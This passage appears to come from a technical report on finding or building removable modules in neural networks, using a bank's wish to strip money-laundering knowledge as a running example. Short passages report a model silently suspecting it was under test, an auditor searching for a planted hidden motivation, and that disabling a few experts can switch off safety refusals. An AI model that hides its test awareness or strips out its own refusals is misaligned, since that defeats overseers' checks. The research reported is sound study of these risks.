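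## Finding separable parts in an ordinary network

The bank's second design relied on a developer who had trained a network to keep its knowledge of money laundering in one removable part. If ordinary training already produced such parts, the officer would only have to find them.

Whether an ordinary network has separable parts depends on what counts as a part. Researchers who looked for specialized neurons mostly concluded that language models aren't modular. More recent work has found separable parts elsewhere, but they are either very broad, such as one that handles everything to do with grammar, or so small that a single word of output can depend on more than a hundred of them.

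### Measuring modularity

The simplest measures use only the weights. Each neuron becomes a point in a graph, and each weight becomes a link whose strength is the weight's size. Software then looks for groups of neurons with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. A standard score for a split into groups $A$ and $B$ is the normalized cut:

$$\text{ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

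Here $\text{cut}(A,B)$ is the total strength of the links between the groups. The volume $\text{vol}(A)$ is the total strength of the links at every neuron in $A$, so a link inside $A$ counts twice. A lower score means a cleaner split. Suppose the links inside each group have a total strength of 45 and the links between the groups have a total strength of 10. Each volume is then 100, and the score is 0.2. If the totals were 25 inside each group and 50 between them, the score would be 1.

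Filan and colleagues used this approach in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They found that trained networks were typically easier to split than networks with random starting weights, and often easier to split than random networks with the same distribution of weights. This was early evidence that ordinary training produces some modular structure, though the networks studied were image classifiers far smaller than today's language models.

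A group of tightly linked neurons doesn't necessarily do a distinct job, so researchers also have to ablate it. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Testing one region isn't enough, because if ablating it harms only the harder of two tasks, that task may simply be more fragile.

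Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this standard into a score. Let $\Delta_A$ be the accuracy lost on task $A$ when they ablate the part assigned to $A$, and let $c_A$ be the accuracy lost on $A$ when they ablate the part assigned to $B$. With $\Delta_B$ and $c_B$ defined the same way, the double dissociation index is

$$\text{DDI} = \max\bigl(\min(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\ 0\bigr)$$

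If the two ablations lower performance by 60 and 50 points on their own tasks and by 5 and 10 points on the other tasks, the index is $0.50 - 0.10 = 0.40$. A perfect separation would score close to 1.

### Separate functions in shared neurons

Many neurons contribute to more than one function, which makes a network look unmodular on both kinds of test. In the graph, a neuron that serves two functions has strong links to both groups of neurons, so any split has to cut some of those links. In an ablation test, switching that neuron off harms both functions.

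The functions may still be separate. Suppose two neurons carry two signals, $a$ for how well two names match and $b$ for how well two dates match:

$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Neither neuron is specialized. But rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers both signals:

$$a = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{h_2-h_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. If the officer switches off the first neuron, later layers wrongly read both signals as 2. If she instead removes the direction that carries $a$, $a$ falls to 0 and $b$ stays at 1. The network has two clean parts, each a direction that spans both neurons.

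Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity on this basis. They take the list of activations $h$ at one layer, compute $z = Qh$, and divide $z$ into a block for each of two functions and a block for everything else. The levels differ in what the matrix $Q$ may do:

- **Separate neurons.** $Q$ can only put the neurons in a different order.
- **Separate subspaces after a rotation.** $Q$ can turn the axes but keeps all lengths and angles. A subspace is a set of directions, like the single directions in the example.
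- **Separate subspaces after a bounded linear map.** $Q$ can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit.

The last level covers signals whose directions aren't at right angles. If $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = b$, no rotation puts $a$ and $b$ on separate axes, but subtracting $h_2$ from $h_1$ gives $a$. Without the limit, a map could separate two almost identical directions by magnifying tiny differences between them.

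### Ablating the parts of small networks

Saha and colleagues first tested recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and carry their state forward. Each had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network had to point away from a signal, and in another it had to report which of two signals was stronger. Some networks computed each neuron's output with the softplus function, whose output can be close to zero. Others used tanh, whose output can be positive or negative.

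| Double dissociation index for the two tasks | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure. They were right at the level of individual neurons, where even a search for the best way to assign neurons to tasks raised the index only to 0.08. The rotation revealed a separation that was not visible in individual neurons, but with a score of 0.47, it is far from complete.

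A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. To test for this, Saha and colleagues tried pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two signals with and without a delay. The index never rose above about 0.05. In a second experiment, ten networks judged either the motion or the colour of a display, and the learned maps averaged 0.26 on the index. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts averaged 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.01, so the separation comes from the networks.

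The second experiment also shows that reading information out along a direction isn't enough to establish that the network depends on that direction. A standard regression found a single direction that tracked the strength of the motion well, but ablating it changed accuracy by less than half a percent. Removing a 15-dimensional subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. Probes used to detect collusion can have the same limitation.

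### Grammar and meaning in a language model

Saha and colleagues tried to separate grammar from meaning in language models. They trained their maps on 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same structure but different words. For instance, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as a sentence about soldiers marching through mud.

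They then tested 627 new sentences by looking for each one's nearest neighbours in each subspace. If the grammar subspace finds a sentence with matching grammar with frequency $s$ and the meaning subspace finds one with frequency $m$, the selectivity for grammar is $(s-m)/s$. Selectivity for meaning works the same way. These are the scores when only the single nearest neighbour counts:

| | Grammar | Meaning |
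|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| After a rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| After a bounded linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The paper lists the model as Pythia 410M in its table but as GPT-2 XL in its text. Both are small and several years old. The score of 0.94 means the meaning subspace found grammatical matches only 6% as often as the grammar subspace did. The separation is weaker in the other direction, where the grammar subspace still found paraphrases about a third as often as the meaning subspace did.

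The abstract describes grammar and meaning as separating under ablation, but Saha and colleagues ablated only the recurrent networks. The language results show that the two kinds of information occupy different directions, but not that removing one subspace would damage the model's grammar while leaving its grasp of meaning intact. Saha and colleagues list that kind of test as a next step for both language and image models.

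The limit on stretching may also be loose. In a related test on an image model, some maps stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, although the separation didn't depend on such extreme maps.

To use the method, the officer would also need to know both functions in advance and have matched examples of each. She could write sentences that differ only in grammar, but it would be much harder to write customer files that differ only in whether they call for knowledge of shell companies. The leftover block also contained information useful for the tasks, so removing a subspace might leave another copy of the knowledge behind.

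### How mixed are the neurons?

In late 2026, researchers reopened the question of whether single neurons can be interpreted. The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent several concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread much of the evidence for superposition. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Using newer tools, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) in Qwen3-32B have one main function.

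The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew, but a stricter reader could count two or three.

More systematic studies support the same conclusion. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 35 billion weights. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert layers for each input, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

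This doesn't contradict the finding that grammar and meaning share neurons. A neuron that responds to one narrow thing can still help with both.

A readable neuron isn't necessarily a removable module, either. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Ablating it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking might also affect its answers about the Bible. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons are mostly readable, but they don't form a compact part that an overseer could remove.

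The task gets harder as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a pseudonymous researcher measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number grew about twentyfold. An explanation that lists every neuron a model needs would therefore get longer as models grow, even if each entry were clear.

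Neurons can still help an overseer who only wants to detect something. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Splitting the weights

Researchers use neurons and subspaces to locate information in a network's activations. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights, and a developer would have to delete weights to remove a capability permanently.

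Lee Sharkey and colleagues began with a version based on attributions, which are estimates of how much each component contributes to an output. Each component was as large as the whole model, so the method needed too much memory for large networks. In 2025, they replaced this version with one that used smaller components and tested them by random ablation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues added ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible and extended the method from toy models and single layers to a complete language model.

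The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Given an input $x$, each piece computes $v_c \cdot x$, which measures how strongly the input contains the pattern $v_c$, and adds that multiple of the pattern $u_c$ to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can find functions that overlap in the same neurons.

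A separate network estimates how important each piece is for each token, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. The method then runs the model with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with importance 1 must stay fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates together to keep the model's output close to the original, both for random choices of $m_c$ and for the most damaging choices found. It also favours decompositions in which each token needs few pieces, each piece rarely matters, and the pieces add up to nearly all of the original matrix.

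The damaging choices guard against overlooking pieces whose effects cancel out. Suppose one piece pushes the bank's network strongly towards approval and another pushes equally strongly against it. Removing both changes nothing, so if we only removed them together, we would wrongly conclude that neither matters, even though removing either one alone would change the decision.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the table that converts tokens to numbers. They found roughly 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 to process each token. When they allowed up to four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the method isn't producing ever finer artificial divisions, as the alternative methods they tested did.

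The decomposition's fit to the original model is much less impressive. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that the method called important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition also held up only against weak attacks. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, its output differed from the original's by 0.83 on a standard measure, but after 160 steps the difference was 25. For comparison, deleting all the weight matrices gives a difference of about 67. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but the gap between the decomposition and the model is still large.

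One of their examples shows how easily a simple ablation test can mislead. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. They found six pieces that could produce this answer almost alone, raising the probability to 0.895. Four carry the information that the princess is female, and two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. But the other pieces still mattered. When they were turned partly on in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. A more faithful account needed 150 pieces, and even with these the probability fell to 0.443 under the same test.

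An officer who kept only one part of a network and still got the right answer could make the same mistake. She would know that the part was sufficient under her test conditions, but not what else the full network was using.

The pieces do allow some precise interventions. In another example, where the model had to close an angle bracket, removing two pieces cut the probability of the right symbol from 0.547 to 0.046 and shifted the model towards other closing symbols. The model apparently still detected that something was open, but not which kind of bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emoticons.

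Knowledge of shell companies would presumably involve a great many such pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues have a way to cluster pieces into larger components, but they rarely used it and have not shown that a cluster can hold a whole capability. The method also takes a lot of compute. The search for damaging ablations adds passes through the network to each training step, and finding the 150 pieces behind one word took another 2,000 optimization steps. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has about 500 times as many weights as this one.

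### Describing activations in words

An overseer can learn something about a network without dividing it completely, for example by translating its activations into text with the method described in the introduction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files. The translated activations showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, though it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular programming benchmark and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

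Anthropic also trained a small model to have a hidden motivation and asked an AI auditor to find it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded more often with the descriptions (12% to 15% of attempts) than with other tools (less than 3%), but it still failed most of the time.

The descriptions can be wrong. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. The officer could catch that kind of error by checking the customer's file, but she couldn't check a claim about the network's reasoning that way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods. Describing each activation also takes hundreds of tokens, so it is impractical to do this for every token of a long file.

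The Jacobian lens, a tool that needs less compute, uses one fixed linear map per layer to list the concepts present in an activation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that drops noisy data when calculating the map and more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Unlike the other method, the lens produces a list of words rather than an explanation in sentences.

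Leading laboratories have also changed what their interpretability teams work on. Anthropic's team spent years trying to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to catch misaligned behaviour and trace its causes, and the concern that reading what models write will reveal less as they improve. Anthropic already monitors models partly by translating their activations into text, but doesn't consider the translations reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

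Cammarata's optimism about neurons could be compatible with this shift. Even if most neurons are readable, the full computation behind an answer could be too large for anyone to follow, just as an overseer can check every step of a divided task and still miss what the steps do together. Translation would help the bank's officer find out whether the network had detected the third director, but it wouldn't give her a part to remove from the copy on the public website.

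## Training networks into clusters, sparse circuits or experts

If ordinary training doesn't produce parts that an overseer can remove cleanly, developers can change the training. They can penalize connections between groups of neurons, hold nearly all the weights at zero, or divide layers into experts and run only a few experts for each token. With all of these methods, the parts take on their roles during training, and researchers have to find out afterwards what the roles are. (Developers can also use labelled data to decide what a part learns.)

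Holding weights at zero multiplies the compute a model needs by 100 to 1,000. Experts, by contrast, save so much compute that developers use them in frontier models, but these experts rarely match a subject that a person would recognize.

### Penalizing connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, look at the weights between two neighbouring layers. They divide the neurons in each layer into the same number of clusters and pair the clusters up. Clusterability is the share of the squared weight that stays inside the pairs:

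$$C = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the same pair}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ in one layer to neuron $j$ in the next. Suppose four neurons feed four others, and the first two on each side form one pair of clusters and the last two form another:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

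The squared weights in the top-left and bottom-right blocks add up to 18 each. The four 1s outside these blocks add 4. Clusterability is therefore $36/40$, or 0.9. Doubling the four outside weights would lower it to $36/52$, or 0.69.

With $k$ equal clusters, random weights score about $1/k$. When Golechha and colleagues searched an ordinary image classifier for its two best clusters, they reached only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. They then trained networks to make

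$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C$$

small, where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual error and $\lambda$ sets how much clusterability counts. They mostly used four clusters and simply made each one a block of neighbouring neurons, because a more careful starting choice brought no lasting benefit.

Filan and colleagues had already trained small networks to be more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy, in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave neurons positions in space and penalized long connections, which produced modular networks on many simple tasks.

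The clustered structure turned out to be easy to produce. One of Golechha and colleagues' networks, a one-layer transformer, learned to add numbers and take the remainder with no loss of performance, even though every component was completely clustered. Clustering also made circuits smaller in an image classifier. A circuit is the set of connections a network needs for a particular job, here recognizing one kind of object. Circuits in the unclustered version had 61% more weights on average. The clustering penalty acted directly on only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so setting those to zero can't explain the difference.

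But the clusters specialized no more than arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network. Golechha and colleagues tested this by running the network with only one cluster switched on, then with only that cluster switched off. In the clustered image classifier, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks, but blocks of the ordinary classifier specialized in particular objects too. When they clustered Gemma, a language model with about a billion weights, and trained it on chemistry questions, its clusters hardly specialized by type of question, and it performed worse than the unclustered version.

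Golechha and colleagues suggest that they may have looked for specialization at the wrong level of detail. Another likely reason is that they clustered only the neuron layers in the language models, so attention layers could still mix information from different clusters. This is consistent with *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), which found that two subnetworks that had to communicate to solve a task reliably specialized only when the connections between them were extremely sparse.

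The penalty itself takes little compute. The bank could easily switch off a cluster in the copy of its network on the public website, but it would have no reason to expect that cluster to hold the knowledge of money laundering.

### Making modules compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, leave the weights unconstrained and control which neurons respond to each input. They divide a layer into $K$ modules and measure the total strength $E_k$ of the activations in each one. The strongest module stays on, and software sets the rest to zero. To train the network, they convert the strengths into shares:

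$$q_k = \frac{\exp(E_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(E_j/\tau)}$$

A smaller $\tau$ gives the strongest module a larger share. They then add a multiple of the following quantity to the usual error:

$$\text{average of } H(q) \;-\; H(\text{average of } q)$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one module has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal. The first term falls when one module clearly has the largest share for each image, and the second rewards equal use of the modules across many images. Without the second term, a module that happened to respond strongly at first would receive more images and learn more from them, and it could end up handling them all. Neither term uses the images' labels.

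Rossigneux and Haroun compared this with an ordinary network and with Golechha and colleagues' method, using four modules and photographs from 100 classes. They measured how much the choice of module reveals about an image's class, a quantity that can't exceed $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. They also switched off each module and compared the drop in accuracy on the classes that mostly used it with the drop on all the others.

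| | Ordinary network | Clustered weights | Competing modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| Information about the class | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Points lost on own classes and on others, second layer | 32.2 and 21.6 | 37.4 and 15.5 | 22.4 and 11.4 |
| Points lost on own classes and on others, third layer | 19.9 and 13.1 | 24.5 and 10.6 | 27.3 and 9.2 |

Competition made the choice of module far more informative but lowered accuracy by about one point. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

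The ablation results are weaker. Switching off a competing module in the second layer lowered scores on its own classes by 11.0 points more than on the others, but the gap was almost as large, 10.6 points, in the ordinary network, where the modules were arbitrary blocks. The benefit was clearer in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2 points compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network, but the other classes still lost 9.2 points. An overseer can therefore learn a good deal about the input from a module that is not safe to remove.

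Rossigneux and Haroun also tried leaving every module on during training while still rewarding clear preferences. The modules developed preferences, but they relied on one another and worked poorly alone. An overseer who finds a module that responds mostly to vehicles therefore can't assume it could handle vehicles without the others. The method's main tests used small image networks, with at most three layers divided into modules, and none used a language model.

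Noise can also make a network form separate parts. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained a small network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on just one input. Ordinary training tends to mix the inputs in the early layers and separate them in later ones. Qian and colleagues added random noise that grew with each neuron's activity. The noise made the later separation inexact, so mixing the inputs increased the error, and the network formed four separate channels. Noise of constant size didn't have this effect. A penalty on the product of squared weights and squared activations produced the same separation without noise.

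Stronger noise produced cleaner channels but larger errors. The method also needs a lot of data, because the network must learn which inputs don't matter for which outputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples grows roughly as $D\,m^D$, where $D$ is the number of separate parts and $m$ reflects how finely the data must cover each input. If $m$ were 5, going from four parts to eight would take 1,250 times as many examples. Their task also divided perfectly into four separate parts, whereas a bank's checks on owners, addresses and accounts depend on one another.

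### Holding most weights at zero

A cluster can still contain dense connections. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many parts of the residual stream.

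To isolate a circuit, Gao and colleagues give the model a simple choice, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. They attach an on-off switch to each node, which is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A node that is off always takes its average value from the training data, whatever the input. They then train the switches to keep

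$$L_{\text{task}} + c\,n$$

small, where $n$ is the number of nodes left on and $c$ sets the price of each one. The result they want is the smallest circuit with a task error of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Across 20 such tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Switching off only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

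The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. The copied signal determines which closing mark the model produces.

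Understanding another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a failure, which is the kind of warning an overseer would like to have before deploying a system. The model decides how many brackets to close in a nested list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close too few brackets on such lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

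Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity, and each took a researcher about a day. The nodes aren't dedicated to one task. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so removing these components might affect other behaviour.

The average-value test is also fairly easy to pass. Gao and colleagues found early on that it was much harder for a circuit to pass a stricter version, in which the unused nodes take values from other real inputs. Similarly, in Bushnaq and colleagues' example of "The princess lost", a small circuit gave the right word until the researchers partly turned on the other pieces.

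### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. The chips that run AI models are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but most weights in a sparse model are zero, and the scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together perform about 60 trillion. Training also requires calculating an update for every weight, including the zeros, to determine which weights to keep at the next step.

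Better software could recover some of this loss, but Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. Even a specially designed chip would need extra space for wiring to handle each weight separately. The researchers therefore don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way.

The results on scaling are mixed. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret, but going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability remained difficult. The researchers hope to match the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

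Follow-up research has examined existing small models more closely instead of building bigger ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. That would help an overseer who wants to know what a particular connection does, but it doesn't make sparse models less expensive to train.

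A developer could instead keep the dense model and use a sparse one to study it. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with "bridges" that convert activations between them at each layer. In one test, they changed a single value in the sparse model to make a double quotation mark look like a single one, then translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on a different choice.

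These results are preliminary, and the dense model had only four layers. Still, this seems the most practical use of the method for a bank, because the network that checks customers could stay dense. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse companion only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals. They also expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large. Knowledge of how to hide money in shell companies would probably involve far more than 12 nodes.

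### How mixtures of experts save compute

The experts in Jacobs and colleagues' 1991 system were small networks that each handled a whole case. In a modern mixture-of-experts model, each expert replaces part of a layer, and a router chooses experts separately for every token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, describe the standard design. If $x$ is the list of numbers for a token, the router multiplies it by a matrix to get a score $h_i(x)$ for each expert, then converts the scores into shares:

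$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(h_i(x))}{\sum_j \exp(h_j(x))}$$

Only the $k$ experts with the largest shares run. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. Their shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's. The other two experts never run.

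Running only a few experts for each token saves computation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and runs 4 of them for each token, so its expert layers do about an eighth of the work of running them all. Models of this kind use only 2% to 15% of their weights for a given input. The developer can add more experts, and so more knowledge, without adding much computation per token, although the computer still has to store them all. Each expert is a dense block of weights, which AI chips handle much better than scattered weights.

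Routing also lets software record precisely which experts ran, and the officer can switch an expert off by preventing the router from choosing it. For each token, gpt-oss-20b chooses 4 experts in each of its 24 layers, which makes 96 choices. If the bank's file on the furniture importer has 40,000 tokens, the log would contain about 3.8 million choices. To use the log, the officer would need to know what each expert does.

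### Why an expert need not match a subject

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert usually handles a collection of narrow, unrelated topics, although the name "expert" suggests a single field such as medicine or law. In their study, one expert responded to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices, and another responded to medical conditions and to electronic components.

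To measure this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if the features were random. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, a smaller open model, so experts have some coherence but cover many unrelated topics.

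Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that topics that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering much, whereas related topics would often need the same weights at the same time. The second is that training usually penalizes uneven use of experts, so if a training batch is mostly about medicine, the router has to spread the medical tokens over many experts to avoid the penalty. The second explanation seems weaker for OLMoE, since each of its batches had 4 million tokens and probably covered many topics.

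An overseer can still describe an expert as a list of topics. In Lasy and colleagues' method, a language model reads examples grouped by feature and writes a description of when the router chooses the expert. Another model then uses the description to predict whether the expert was active in new passages. The F1 score combines the share of active cases the predictor finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most common tokens, and 0.26 for always predicting "active".

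This is progress, but it would be unreliable as an alarm. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, predictions based on the descriptions caught 64% of the active cases, and only 47% of the positive predictions were right. Descriptions also get longer as they cover more features.

According to Lasy and colleagues, Fayyaz and colleagues (2026) could reliably turn a model's safety refusals on or off by disabling a small set of experts. This shows that those experts contributed to refusals, but they may also have had other functions. Anyone with the weights of such a model might be able to remove its refusals in the same way. If the bank found experts that contributed to answers about money laundering, removing them could also damage its website's answers on other subjects that rely on those experts.

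Developers could make experts easier to interpret by using many more of them. Models typically have 8 to 128 experts per layer, far fewer than the number of topics in their training data, so each expert has to cover several topics. Lasy and colleagues cite two designs, one called Monet, in which the router's choices became easier to interpret with many more experts. But at least one of these designs needs more experts than would make the best use of compute, so a developer who wanted interpretable experts would have to give up some of the efficiency that makes experts attractive.

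Interpreting experts in combination might avoid that drawback. There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so a combination could correspond to a much narrower topic than a single expert does. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying these combinations, or the path a token takes through experts in successive layers, but they haven't tested whether either is easier to interpret. A combination would be harder to switch off than a single expert, because each of its experts also belongs to thousands of other combinations.

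## Modules that hold one capability and can be switched off

Clusters, sparse circuits and experts take on their roles during training, so they don't let the bank choose which part of its network will hold knowledge of money laundering. The bank can choose if a developer labels the training texts that explain how to launder money. The training software can then let those texts change mainly one small set of weights, which the bank can later remove.

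In research models of up to 5 billion weights, removing such a set of weights leaves the network with about as little knowledge of a subject as one never trained on the marked texts. Developers need only one training run to achieve this. But a network can also learn a good deal about a subject from unmarked texts.

### Labels that decide which weights can change

At each training step, software calculates a gradient for every weight, the rate at which the prediction error would change with that weight, and adjusts the weight slightly to lower the error. Ordinarily any text can change any weight, so knowledge of one subject spreads across the network.

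Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control where the network learns from each text. In its simplest form, the update for a weight $\theta_k$ is

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\, m_k(z)\, \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_k}$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $L(z)$ is the network's error on it and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_k(z)$ depends on the example's label. A mask of 1 gives ordinary training, and a mask of 0 freezes the weight for that example.

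Suppose a general weight is 0.50 and a weight in the money-laundering module is 0.10, and a text about shell companies gives them gradients of 2 and 3. With a step size of 0.01, ordinary training would change the weights to 0.48 and 0.07. If the mask freezes the general weight, that weight stays at 0.50 and training on the text changes only the module.

The mask does not affect the prediction itself, so the module can rely on the rest of the network for grammar and accounting and only has to add what the rest lacks.

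Cloud and colleagues found that routing a few words could capture a wider subject. In one language model, they let the word "California" update only the weights that write to a single entry of the residual stream. That entry also became associated with the unrouted words "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento". In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Removing the neurons at first raised the model's error even more on ordinary text than on virology text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little ordinary training and tested whether two virology documents would restore the lost knowledge. Afterwards, its error was still 0.18 above the original level on virology text, but only 0.03 above on ordinary text.

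### How GRAM trains its modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, turned this idea into a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They developed it at AE Studio with Anthropic. Each neuron layer gets one large core module and a small auxiliary module for every specialist subject. If $h$ is the layer's input, its output is

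$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h)$$

where $E_i$ is the module for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Labels set these switches during training, whereas a mixture of experts learns its own routing. The rules depend on the kind of text in the batch:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module with probability $q$ | Everything that runs |
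| Text on subject $i$ | The core and module $i$ | Module $i$ always, the core with probability $p$ |

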